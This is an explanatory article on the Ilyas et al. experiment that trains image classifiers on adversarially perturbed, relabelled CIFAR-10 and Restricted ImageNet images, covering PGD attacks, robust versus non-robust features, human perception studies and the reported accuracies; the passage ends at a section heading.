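# Training on adversarially relabelled images that look mislabelled to humans

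## Adversarial examples and the question the experiment asks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is usually too slight for a person to notice. Almost every image that a neural network classifies correctly can be altered in this way, and for years many researchers treated this as a fault in the models that better training would eventually remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested a different explanation by using adversarial examples as training data. They altered each training image so that an existing classifier assigned it to another class, labelled the image with that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. A person looking at this training set would see, for example, frogs labelled as trucks. The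 new classifier still did far better than guessing on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The classifiers in this experiment are deep neural networks, which are chains of simple functions called layers. A network's output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes a classifier geometrically, as dividing the space of all possible images into labelled regions that meet at decision boundaries.

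Training sets the weights. It uses a collection of labelled images, called the training set, and a loss function, which gives a large number when the network's scores disagree with the labels. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss over the training set. Standard training does only this, with no defence against perturbed inputs.

The purpose of lowering the loss on the training set is to get a network that labels new images correctly. A large network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on others, so researchers hold back a second collection, the test set, and report the share of it that the network labels correctly. The relabelling experiment alters only the training set. The clean test set keeps its original images and correct labels, so a network cannot score well on it by memorising the wrong training labels.

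Ilyas and colleagues used two datasets. One is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, spread evenly over 10 classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Random guessing is right 10 percent of the time, which is the baseline for any CIFAR-10 score.

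The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, comes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with a thousand classes. The MIT team merged some of those classes into nine groups (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and dropped the rest, because networks that withstand perturbations were hard to train on all of ImageNet. Random guessing among nine groups is right about 11 percent of the time, but comparing a classifier with that figure makes it look better than it is, because the groups are unequal. The dog group contains 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes used, so if every ImageNet class supplies equally many test images, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58 percent. CIFAR-10 has equal classes, so accuracy on it is easier to compare with chance.

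### How a small change can have a large effect

The experiment measures the size of a change to an image with the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance in thousands of dimensions. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' corresponding numbers. The largest distance allowed is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues set ε to 0.5, with every brightness value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, a perturbation of that size changes each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are about 55 apart.

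A targeted adversarial example is one made to produce a particular wrong answer. Given a classifier C, an image x and a target class t, it is an image x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε and C(x′) = t.

Random noise of the same length almost never does this. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of random noise to change most networks' answers, but that nearly every image is very close to the decision boundary in a few directions.

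A simple linear example helps explain the gap. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of an image's 3,072 values, each multiplied by either +1 or −1. A random step of length 0.5 raises some terms and lowers others, so the score typically shifts by only about 0.5. A step that moves every value by 0.009 in the direction of its multiplier's sign is about as long, but it raises every term, so the score increases by nearly 28. Real networks are not linear like this, and linearity does not account for every adversarial example, but this case shows why a step in the worst direction can change the score far more than a random step of the same length.

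There is a known defence. In adversarial training, each training step first looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on the perturbed image with its correct label. In symbols, it replaces the average of the loss L(x, y) by the average of

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y).

The result is a robust model, whose answers rarely change under small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the robust model that Ilyas and colleagues trained classified 90.83 percent of clean test images correctly, and 70.90 percent under attack with ε = 0.5. Their standard model classified 95.25 percent of clean images correctly, 4.42 points more, but none under the same attack. One possible explanation for the robust model's lower clean accuracy is that it had to give up some signals that were helping.

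### Robust and non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any pattern in an image that can be measured as a number, such as how much of the picture looks like fur, or a weighted sum of pixel values that no one could describe in words. Many features help predict the class. A robust feature still indicates the right class after any allowed perturbation. Pointed ears, for example, remain visible when each pixel's brightness changes by two steps. A non-robust feature predicts the class on ordinary images, but a perturbation too small for a person to see can reverse its link to the class.

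The 2019 paper makes this precise for two classes. Let the label y be +1 for one class (cats, say) and −1 for the other (dogs). A feature f is a function from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled so that over the data its mean is 0 and its variance 1. Write E for the average over images and labels drawn from the data. Then:

- f is useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0, which means that f tends to be positive on cats and negative on dogs;
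- f is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0, so that the tendency survives even when an adversary picks the worst perturbation for each image;
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it meets the first condition and fails the second.

(The paper attaches numbers to the first two conditions, calling a feature ρ-useful or γ-robustly useful when the average is at least ρ or γ.)

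For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x plus a constant, the most damaging δ has length ε and points in the direction of −y·w, which lowers y·f by ε‖w‖₂ for every image. The feature is therefore robustly useful exactly when E[y·f(x)] is larger than ε‖w‖₂. With ε = 0.5, a feature with E[y·f(x)] = 0.9 and ‖w‖₂ = 0.2 falls to 0.8 under attack and stays useful. One with E[y·f(x)] = 0.3 and ‖w‖₂ = 4 falls to −1.7 and points to the wrong class on average. Because every feature has variance 1, a large ‖w‖₂ means that natural images differ very little along that direction; in the second example, their standard deviation along it is only a quarter. Non-robust linear features are thus directions along which natural images vary little, but that variation correlates with the class, and a small perturbation can overwrite it.

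Standard training does not penalize a classifier for using such features. In the paper's simplified model, a classifier is a weighted sum of features, and the loss falls whenever that sum agrees better with the label. This loss does not measure how a feature would hold up under attack, but the loss in adversarial training does, because it is computed on the worst perturbation of each input.

These definitions soon drew criticism. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies, and Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) gave an overview of the exchange in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. He argued that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the natural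 data. Such a function copies the robust feature on images that actually occur but gives very different values on images very close to them. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition, and finding them in one dataset tells us nothing specific about it.

Gabriel Goh of OpenAI raised a related worry in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). If a robust, predictive feature is added to a fragile one that predicts nothing, the sum can count as useful and non-robust, even though only its robust part is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such mixtures but reply that the experiment excludes them, because a perturbation could flip only the useless part of the mixture, and a network that learned from flipped useless parts would fail on clean images. That seems right, so the definitions serve mostly as vocabulary, and the case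 for useful non-robust features in real photographs has to rest on the results of training on the relabelled images.

### Two explanations, and how training can separate them

The MIT team set out two possibilities, which their replies in *Distill* call World 1 and World 2.

In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit quirks of a particular model. The network depends on directions unrelated to the classes, perhaps because of accidents in its finite training sample, and an attacker who pushes an image along one of them changes the network's answer without adding anything that belongs to the target class. Several earlier theories fit this picture. Tanay and Griffin (2016), for instance, blamed overfitting. They argued that a decision boundary extends beyond the region that real images occupy and can lie very close to that region in places. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) remark in *Discussion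 and Author Responses* that World 1 would be good news, since robustness might then come from building models with fewer bugs.

In World 2, the perturbation alters patterns that do predict the class. Pushing a dog image towards "cat" adds a faint version of something found in real cat photographs. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that pushes a dog towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack may well make the dog picture slightly bluer. Fixing bugs would not help much here, because the patterns the network learned do hold in the data.

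Attacking the original classifier cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because it outputs "cat" for the perturbed dog under both. A perturbation computed for one network often works on another, independently trained one (an effect called transfer), but this does little to settle the question. Shared predictive patterns would explain transfer, though two networks trained on similar data might also pick up the same quirks.

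The experiment tests whether a network that has never seen correct labels can learn the classes from the perturbations. The researchers label the perturbed dog "cat", do the same across the whole training set, and train a new classifier. When the new labels are random, the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting them, but the perturbation always points towards the label, so the new classifier will tend to learn whatever the perturbations contain. The researchers then test it on unperturbed images.

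Suppose World 1 holds and the original network relied on some measurement f that was positive for "cat" only by an accident of its training sample. Every image relabelled "cat" now has f pushed up, and every image relabelled "dog" has f pushed down. The new classifier easily learns that a positive f means "cat", and it may fit its training set very well. But in fresh photographs f is positive as often for dogs as for cats, so the rule is right half the time, which is chance for two classes. In World 2, f is higher in real cat photographs, so a rule learned from perturbed dogs also works on real cats.

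Success in this test would show that some perturbations carry information about the classes, but not that all of them do. As Nakkiran argued, some adversarial examples can rely on such information while others are bugs. Engstrom and colleagues claim that removing the bugs would still leave some adversarial examples, and say in their replies that they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs.

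The new classifier scored 63.3 percent on CIFAR-10's clean test set when the team drew the target classes at random, and 43.7 percent when each original class had one fixed target. Chance is 10 percent. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations alter patterns that predict the class, and World 1 alone cannot explain adversarial examples.

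## How the relabelled training set is made

The procedure starts from an ordinary labelled training set and ends with a second one of the same size, in which every picture looks almost unchanged but most or all of the labels are wrong. The pseudocode that Ilyas and colleagues published amounts to four steps:

1. Train a source model C on the original images and their correct labels, with standard training.
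2. For each image x with label y, choose a target class t.
3. Search within distance ε of x for the image on which the source model's loss for class t is lowest.
4. Store that image with the label t, and drop y.

Step 3 in symbols is

x_adv = arg min over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε of L_C(x′, t),

where L_C(x′, t) is the loss of the source model on x′ if t were the right answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t, so a low loss means that the model is confident in t.

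The researchers add x_adv to the set with label t even if the search failed and the source model still gives it the original class. Including these failures hardly matters with a standard source model, which small perturbations fool very easily, but it does with a robust one. The researchers perturb each image once, against a finished model, and then train the new classifier on the fixed set in the standard way, whereas adversarial training keeps computing new perturbations against the current network. They also put the CIFAR-10 versions online, so anyone can train on the same images.

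### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates x_adv in many small steps, because the loss of a deep network is too complicated a function of the image for a formula to give x_adv directly. PGD holds the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. For each pixel value, the image gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

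Starting from x₀ = x, each step has two parts. The first moves the image a fixed distance α against the gradient g = ∇L_C(xₖ, t):

z = xₖ − α · g / ‖g‖₂.

The second brings the result back if it has strayed too far from the original:

xₖ₊₁ = x + min(1, ε / ‖z − x‖₂) · (z − x).

When ε is 0.5, the second part leaves z unchanged if z is 0.4 from the original. If z is 0.58 away, the second part multiplies the perturbation by 0.5/0.58, or about 0.86, which shortens it to 0.5 without changing its direction. This step is the projection in the method's name, and *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) gives the same rule for L2 attacks.

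"Normalised steps" means dividing the gradient by its own length, which *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) describes as standard practice in the L2 setting. Both of those papers present the attack in its untargeted form, which raises the loss for the correct class regardless of which wrong answer results. The relabelling experiment requires a particular wrong answer, so its attack lowers the loss for t instead.

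The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the target class t rises, so steps proportional to the gradient would slow down soon after the model's prediction changed. Normalising the gradient keeps every step the same length, so the attack continues past the decision boundary towards the image within the budget that the source model classifies as t with the highest confidence.

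The MIT team used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers, as the source model. They ran 100 PGD steps of length 0.1 on each image, with ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 3 for Restricted ImageNet. A perturbation therefore needs at least 5 steps to reach its full length on CIFAR-10 and at least 30 on Restricted ImageNet, which leaves up to 95 and 70 steps, respectively, to refine its direction. In these remaining steps, the projection cancels any movement directly away from the original image, and the rest of the step moves the image along the surface of a sphere of radius ε towards points where the model scores the target class higher. The team used only 7 steps per image for adversarial training, which has to repeat the attack throughout training. Each step needs one gradient, so building a relabelled set takes roughly as much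 computation as a hundred ordinary training passes over the data.

### One image from start to finish

For example, a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10 might be assigned "ship" in the draw for its target class. The numbers that follow are illustrative. The source model gives "ship" a probability of 0.0001 for the unaltered photograph, so the loss for that class is about 9.2. The gradient then shows which of the 3,072 values to raise and which to lower, and in what proportion, to make "ship" more probable. PGD moves the image 0.1 in that direction, computes a new gradient there, and repeats.

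After a few steps "ship" has the highest score, but the attack continues. By the hundredth step the model may give "ship" a probability of 0.999, with a loss of about 0.001. The image is at a distance of at most 0.5 from the original photograph and still shows a cat. It goes into the new training set labelled "ship", with no record of its original label, "cat".

For the deterministic-target set, the team runs a separate attack on the unaltered photograph. The target is now "deer", the class after "cat" in the list. The two relabelled sets are built from the same 50,000 photographs, with different labels and different small changes.

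### How small the change is

A perturbation of length ε that changes all d values of an image equally changes each by ε/√d. For CIFAR-10, this is a little over two brightness levels. The budget of 3 for Restricted ImageNet is six times as large, but the images are also larger. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, an image has 150,528 values, so the change to each value is slightly smaller than for CIFAR-10.

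| | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget ε (L2) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Step length | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps | 100 | 100 |
| Fewest steps to reach the budget | 5 | 30 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 (at 224 × 224) |
| Change per value if spread evenly | 2.3 levels of 255 | 2.0 levels of 255 |

Real perturbations are uneven, which the L2 limit allows because it restricts only their total size. An attack that concentrated the largest allowed CIFAR-10 perturbation in an 8-by-8 patch could change each value there by about 9 levels. In a single pixel, it could shift all three colour values by about 74, which a person might well see as a speck. But the gradient spreads the change over most of the picture, so the figure for an even change still gives the right scale.

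### The two rules for choosing the target

In the random-target set, D_rand, the pseudocode draws the target t uniformly from all the classes, including the correct one, whatever the image shows. About 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images therefore keep their correct label, and PGD increases the source model's confidence in that label. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the images in their relabelled data "all appear incorrectly labeled" is not quite true of D_rand.

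Before the perturbation is added, knowing what an image shows does not help in guessing its new label, even though 5,000 of the new labels are correct. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and the draw labels about 500 of them "cat", about 500 "ship", and so on through all ten classes. P(t | y) is therefore 1/10 for every new label t and original label y. If the draw left out the correct class, no cat would be labelled "cat", and a classifier could learn from the visible content which label to rule out.

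The deterministic-target set, D_det, uses the rule

t = (y + 1) mod C,

where C here stands for the number of classes, numbered from 0 to C − 1. Each class takes the name of the next one in the list, and the last takes the name of the first: CIFAR-10 cats become deer, dogs become frogs and trucks become airplanes. Every label is wrong, and wrong in the same way for all images of a class. A classifier could therefore fit these labels from the visible content alone, by learning to call cats "deer", which makes D_det the harder test of whether a network picks up anything from the perturbations.

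The rules also differ in how much they use the correct labels. For D_rand, the correct labels are used only to train the source model, so any information the set holds about the real classes came through that model. For D_det, they also determine the target label, which is always misleading.

### Do the labels look wrong to people?

Ilyas and colleagues call the perturbed images "nearly indistinguishable from the originals" and conclude that a human observer would think the new labels are incorrect. They support this with sample images that let a reader compare each original with its perturbed versions, but they don't report testing it with people.

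Sample images and a change of two brightness levels are probably enough to show that a person would still see a cat. But the authors also make the stronger claim that the relabelled data lack "any predictive human-visible information". A perturbation could leave the cat recognisable and still make it look slightly more like a ship. Readers glancing at the samples would not notice this, because they would still clearly see a cat.

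Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that perturbations which transfer strongly between networks also affect the choices of people who see the images only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested smaller perturbations with unlimited viewing time. Their most informative experiment showed participants two versions of one photograph, say of an omelette, perturbed towards different classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Participants judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. They tended to pick the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about. Neither version contains a cat or a truck, so the visible content can't guide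 the answer. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain the result either, because the preferred version changed with the question.

Participants chose in the direction of the perturbation 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. This small effect was statistically reliable with 389 participants, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. A neural network not used to make the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3 percent of the time. People made relatively few errors when classifying single perturbed images, even when pixel values changed by up to 16 levels.

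The smallest of these perturbations are similar in size to those in the relabelled sets. On a 256-by-256 image, changing every value by 2 levels gives an L2 length of about 3.5, close to the budget for Restricted ImageNet. But the MIT team computed its attacks against a single ResNet-50, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues used a group of networks at once, which tends to favour patterns that many models share. Their photographs were also far larger than the 32-by-32 thumbnails of CIFAR-10, so the 52 percent doesn't apply directly to the relabelled sets.

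Researchers also disagree about how well people can predict the labels machines give to images that look plainly odd, such as collages of features and patterns resembling television static. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate these labels. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines is weak, partly reflects educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and falls to near chance under tighter controls. This dispute has limited bearing on the relabelled sets, because their alterations are much harder to see.

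How much a perturbation affects people also depends on the kind of model it was computed against. Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, confirmed that people are only very weakly sensitive to small perturbations computed against ordinary networks. But when the perturbations were computed against robust models with an L2 budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's reports no longer named the original class. That budget is ten times the larger of the two in the relabelling experiment, and the main relabelled sets come from a standard model, so their perturbations should affect people much less.

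"Look mislabelled to humans" is therefore a fair description if it means that people asked to name the object would give the original class. The claim that the perturbations contain nothing a person could respond to goes beyond the evidence, and is probably false for photographs of ordinary size. A person in these studies judges one picture or pair at a time, while the new classifier trains on 50,000 images whose perturbations all point towards their labels. A cue that barely affects a human choice could be enough for a network to learn from over that many examples. Human judgements therefore can't rule out that the new classifier learns partly from faint versions of patterns that people also use, such as a slight blue tint for "airplane". Testing that requires measurements on the perturbations themselves.

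## What random and deterministic targets leave for a classifier to learn

Standard training uses any pattern that agrees with the labels, whether or not a person can see it, so what a new classifier learns from a relabelled set depends on which patterns agree with the new labels. The random and deterministic rules for choosing the target differ mainly in how they treat the visible content. Ilyas and colleagues express this difference as two conditions on correlations.

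### The two conditions

Both conditions use the two-class setting of the feature definitions. Write x′ for a perturbed image, t for its new label and E for the average over the relabelled set. For the random-target set, D_rand, the aim is

- E[t·f(x′)] > 0 if f is a useful, non-robust feature of the original data;
- E[t·f(x′)] ≈ 0 for every other feature.

For the deterministic-target set, D_det, it is

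- E[t·f(x′)] > 0 if f is a useful, non-robust feature of the original data;
- E[t·f(x′)] < 0 if f is a robustly useful feature of the original data;
- any value if f is useless on the original data.

Useless features can take any value because they can have little effect on the outcome. A classifier may use one to fit the new labels, but doing so does not help on the clean test set.

By definition, robust features must point away from the new label t in D_det. With two classes, the deterministic rule makes t = −y. For a robust feature, the average of y·f(x′) stays at or above some positive number γ under any allowed perturbation, so the average of t·f(x′) stays at or below −γ. In D_rand, t is independent of y, so t·f(x) averages zero before the attack, and the attack can raise that average only as far as it can move f.

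For a linear feature with weights w, the attack can move f by at most ε‖w‖₂. With ε = 0.5, the two linear features used earlier to illustrate the definitions give these limits:

| | Robust feature (‖w‖₂ = 0.2) | Non-robust feature (‖w‖₂ = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of y·f on clean images | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Largest shift, ε‖w‖₂ | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average of t·f in D_rand, at most | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average of t·f in D_det, at most | −0.8 | 1.7 |

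An attack has a single budget for all features, so it cannot normally reach the limit for every one of them.

Ilyas and colleagues say that their procedure only approximates the two conditions. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and set each correlation by hand, so they used trained models instead. The table shows one way the approximation can fail, where a robust feature in D_rand ends up slightly correlated with the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found some of this correlation in the real dataset.

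The requirement that useful non-robust features agree with t is less certain to hold. The paper infers from the source model's confident assignment of x′ to class t that some non-robust features must now go with t, but this confidence shows only that the patterns the model relies on now point to t. The source model would be just as confident in World 1, where adversarial perturbations exploit quirks with no link to the real classes. The construction therefore doesn't guarantee this part of either condition, which remains a hypothesis to be tested by the new classifier's score on clean images.

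### An example with two features

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, a visible feature r = y and a faint feature n = 0.1y. Both identify the class perfectly on clean data. The attack adds 0.2t to n and leaves r unchanged. A change of 0.2 can reverse the sign of n but not of r, so n is non-robust and r is robust.

There are four possible combinations of original class and target:

| Original class y | New label t | r | n after the attack |
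| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.3 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |

D_rand contains all four kinds of image in equal numbers. On its own, r does not predict the label there, because half the images with r = +1 are labelled +1 and half are labelled −1. The sign of n always equals the label t, so a classifier that learns to answer with the sign of n fits the whole training set. It is also right on every clean image, where n = 0.1y.

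D_det contains only the two middle rows, in which t = −y. The sign of n still gives the new label every time, but so does minus the sign of r, so nothing in the training set favours one rule over the other. On clean data, the sign of n is always right and minus the sign of r is always wrong.

Other rules also fit. In every row of the table, n − 0.1r equals 0.2t, so a classifier could learn to subtract the part of n that the visible content predicts, leaving only what the attack added. The least-squares linear fit to D_rand does this. It is 5n − 0.5r, which equals t on every training image and 0 on every clean one, so it gives no basis for choosing a class for clean images. In real photographs, a network probably can't predict the faint patterns exactly from the visible content. But the example shows that a classifier can fit the relabelled images perfectly and still score badly on clean ones,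 even when the perturbations act on a pattern that does predict the class.

### Why one relabelled set was not enough

The weakness of D_rand is that a classifier trained on it could score well using very little visible information. In its reply to Goh, the MIT team illustrated this with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and a single, plainly robust feature f that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Because the target label t is random, f is uncorrelated with it at first. An attack towards t then changes f from the true label y to y + 0.1t, which raises the average of t·f from 0 to 0.1.

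A linear classifier trained on this feature gets a weight of about 0.1, and only the sign of the weight affects which class it predicts. Because the weight is positive, the classifier gives every cat a positive score and every dog a negative one. It is therefore right on all clean images, although it matches only half of its training labels. A high clean score after training on D_rand could therefore come from a weak correlation between the labels and the visible features that people use.

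With deterministic targets, the same attack produces the opposite result. It still moves the feature towards the new label by 0.1t, but the visible content now contributes −t, so the feature becomes −t + 0.1t = −0.9t. The weight is therefore negative, and the classifier is wrong on every clean image. The MIT team named this concern as one of its main reasons for building D_det.

The same goes for the mixed features from *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. An attack may push the robust part of these features slightly towards t, and in D_rand that could teach the new classifier the real classes. In D_det the robust part still points to the wrong class, so a classifier that uses it does worse on clean images.

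The visible content of D_det would teach a classifier to answer with the class that follows the true one in the list. Suppose a classifier does this and recognises objects as well as the team's standard CIFAR-10 model, which is 95.25 percent accurate. It gives the correct answer only when it mistakes an image for the class just before the true one, so its accuracy on clean images is at most 4.75 percent, less than half the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. An above-chance clean score after training on D_det is therefore stronger evidence that the classifier learned from something other than the visible content than the same score after training on D_rand, because the visible content of D_det should pull the score below chance.

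Something like this seems to have happened in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). The experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and an attack that could change up to 10 of an image's 784 pixels by any amount. Networks scored 28.4 percent on clean digits when trained with random targets and 0.71 percent when trained with deterministic targets. The random-target result suggests that the perturbations carried some information about the digits (perhaps visibly, since a pixel could change completely). With deterministic targets, the networks apparently learned from the original digit instead. A low score on D_det therefore doesn't rule out informative perturbations. It shows only that the networks relied more on the visible content.

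(Kumano and colleagues drew their random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so their networks could learn to rule out the visible class, which works slightly against a good clean score. With only two classes, drawing from the wrong ones would leave a single choice and turn the random rule into the deterministic one.)

Visible content does not always mislead in the CIFAR-10 version of D_det. Each label moves one place along the list, so birds become cats and ships become trucks. Only cars, which become birds, and horses, which become ships, switch between animal and vehicle. Whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle is surely a robust feature in the ordinary sense, yet it agrees with the new label for eight of the ten classes.

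A classifier that learned only to tell animals from vehicles could give all animals one animal label and all vehicles one vehicle label. It would be right on two of the ten classes, or 20 percent of clean images. For D_det on CIFAR-10, 20 percent is therefore a safer threshold than 10 percent for ruling out help from the visible content. The reported accuracy of 43.7 percent is well above both.

On Restricted ImageNet, the deterministic rule removes the advantage of always answering "dog", because the dog photographs in D_det are labelled as another group. A classifier that always gave the most common training label would name that other group. No other group has more than 21 of the 203 classes, so if each class had equally many test images, this classifier would score about 10 percent at most, compared with 58 percent for always answering "dog". In D_rand, all nine labels are about equally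 common, so label frequencies don't help.

### Why success on D_det is surprising

In the two-feature example, both rules fit D_det perfectly, but a simple learner does not treat them equally. Take a linear classifier with the score a·r + b·n, and train it by gradient descent from a = b = 0. Every training image has r = −t and n = 0.1t, so each step changes a by ten times as much as b, in the opposite direction. After any amount of training the weights are

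a = −c and b = 0.1c, for some positive number c.

On a training image the score is c·t + 0.01c·t. The visible feature supplies a hundred times as much of it as the faint one, because it is ten times larger and has ten times the weight. On a clean image, where r = y and n = 0.1y, the score is

−c·y + 0.01c·y = −0.99c·y,

which has the wrong sign every time. The rule that would work on clean data is available, and this learner hardly uses it.

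Spreading the faint signal over thousands of pixels does not help. Let a clean image be yμ, where μ is a list of numbers of any length, and let the attack add tδ. With t = −y, every training image is t(δ − μ), and the same learner ends up with weights proportional to δ − μ. On clean images it is right only if

δ·μ > ‖μ‖₂²,

which requires δ to be longer than μ. Since the two classes are 2‖μ‖₂ apart, the perturbation would have to cover more than half the distance between them. A perturbation of that length could carry an image of one class past the midpoint towards the other, and nobody would call it small. For this learner, then, a small perturbation always loses to the visible content, however many faint features it changes.

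Ilyas and colleagues found that deep networks trained on D_det instead predicted the original class on clean images more often than the shifted label. Engstrom and colleagues used this finding in their reply to Nakkiran, who had suggested that PGD might leak features into the images. They argued that if the attack added only a little useful information, the new classifier should still rely mainly on the visible content and its wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* concludes that networks can learn non-robust features even when robust ones also predict the training labels, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) interprets D_det the same way.

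The difference probably arises because the visible class is harder for a network to recognise than the example suggests. Cats in photographs vary in pose, colour and background, so a network has to learn a complicated function of the pixels to recognise one. The attack adjusts each image over a hundred steps so that the source model assigns it to the target class. The resulting pattern may be faint in brightness but more consistent across images, and easier for a similar network to learn. That would explain why the size of a pattern in pixel values is a poor guide to what a deep network learns first, though the score on D_det alone can't confirm it.

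There has been more theoretical progress on random targets than on this competition. Kumano and colleagues explain the case t = −y in a simplified network, but only by assuming that standard training relies on non-robust features alone, which excludes r from the start. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a more general result about learning from mislabelled adversarial examples.

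## The reported accuracies and how they were measured

The main comparison in the 2019 paper covers six classifiers, one for each version of the two datasets. Ilyas and colleagues tested all six on unperturbed, correctly labelled images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |
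| *Guessing, all classes equally likely* | 10% | 11% |
| *Always the most common test class* | 10% | about 58% |

The last two rows are baselines for programs that ignore the image.

On CIFAR-10, training on D_rand instead of the ordinary training set lowers test accuracy by 32.0 points, and training on D_det lowers it by 51.6. The ordinary classifier gets about one test image in 21 wrong, compared with more than one in three for the D_rand classifier and more than half for the D_det classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe training on D_det as producing a "well-generalizing classifier", which is a generous description of the CIFAR-10 result.

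Both scores are far above chance. Random guessing on 10,000 images would almost always score between 9 and 11 percent. Ordinary training beats guessing by 85.3 points. Training on D_rand keeps about 62 percent of that advantage, and training on D_det keeps about 40 percent.

The losses on Restricted ImageNet are smaller, at 8.7 points for D_rand and 32.2 for D_det. These figures are harder to interpret, because more than half of the test images probably show dogs.

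The paper gives one accuracy for each training set and doesn't report how much it varies across repeated runs. The limited number of test images makes each accuracy uncertain by only about half a point, but networks that start from different random weights also score somewhat differently. A difference of a point or two from someone else's results is therefore weak evidence of a real discrepancy.

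### Where the lost accuracy goes

Part of the accuracy lost on D_det comes from the visible content. The MIT team also scored its CIFAR-10 classifier against the shifted test labels, which name the next class in the list. The classifier gave the true class for 43.7 percent of clean images, the next class for 16.2 percent, and each of the other eight classes for about 5 percent on average. If its mistakes had fallen evenly on the nine wrong classes, the next class would have received only 6.3 percent. Some of the excess may be ordinary confusion, since the list puts cats next to deer and deer next to dogs. But a classifier that learns from the visible content of D_det will make exactly this mistake, so that content probably accounts for much of the excess.

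Most of the errors are of other kinds, and D_rand loses 32 points even though its visible content favours no wrong class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* suggests two possible reasons: an attack uses only some of the patterns that distinguish the classes, and the training images are perturbed while the test images are clean.

A companion experiment by the MIT team fits the first of these suggestions. The team started from a random training image and altered it until the source model responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated training image. In symbols, they searched for the image x_r that minimises

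‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where x is the second image and g(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. They then gave x_r the label of x. The result still looked more like the starting image, so most labels again seemed wrong, but a classifier trained on these images scored 87.68 percent on CIFAR-10's clean test set.

That is 24 points more than D_rand gave, probably because this procedure copies everything the source model detects in a real image of the class, whereas PGD only has to raise one class score. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team took 1,000 steps per image and lists no perturbation budget for this procedure, so the changes may be larger. Still, it suggests that 63.3 percent is a limit of that attack and training run, and that a model can learn a good deal more from a standard model's fragile patterns. Accuracy fell to 45.6 percent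 when the starting images were random noise, which the team tentatively attributes to the training images being too unlike real ones.

### Choosing the training settings

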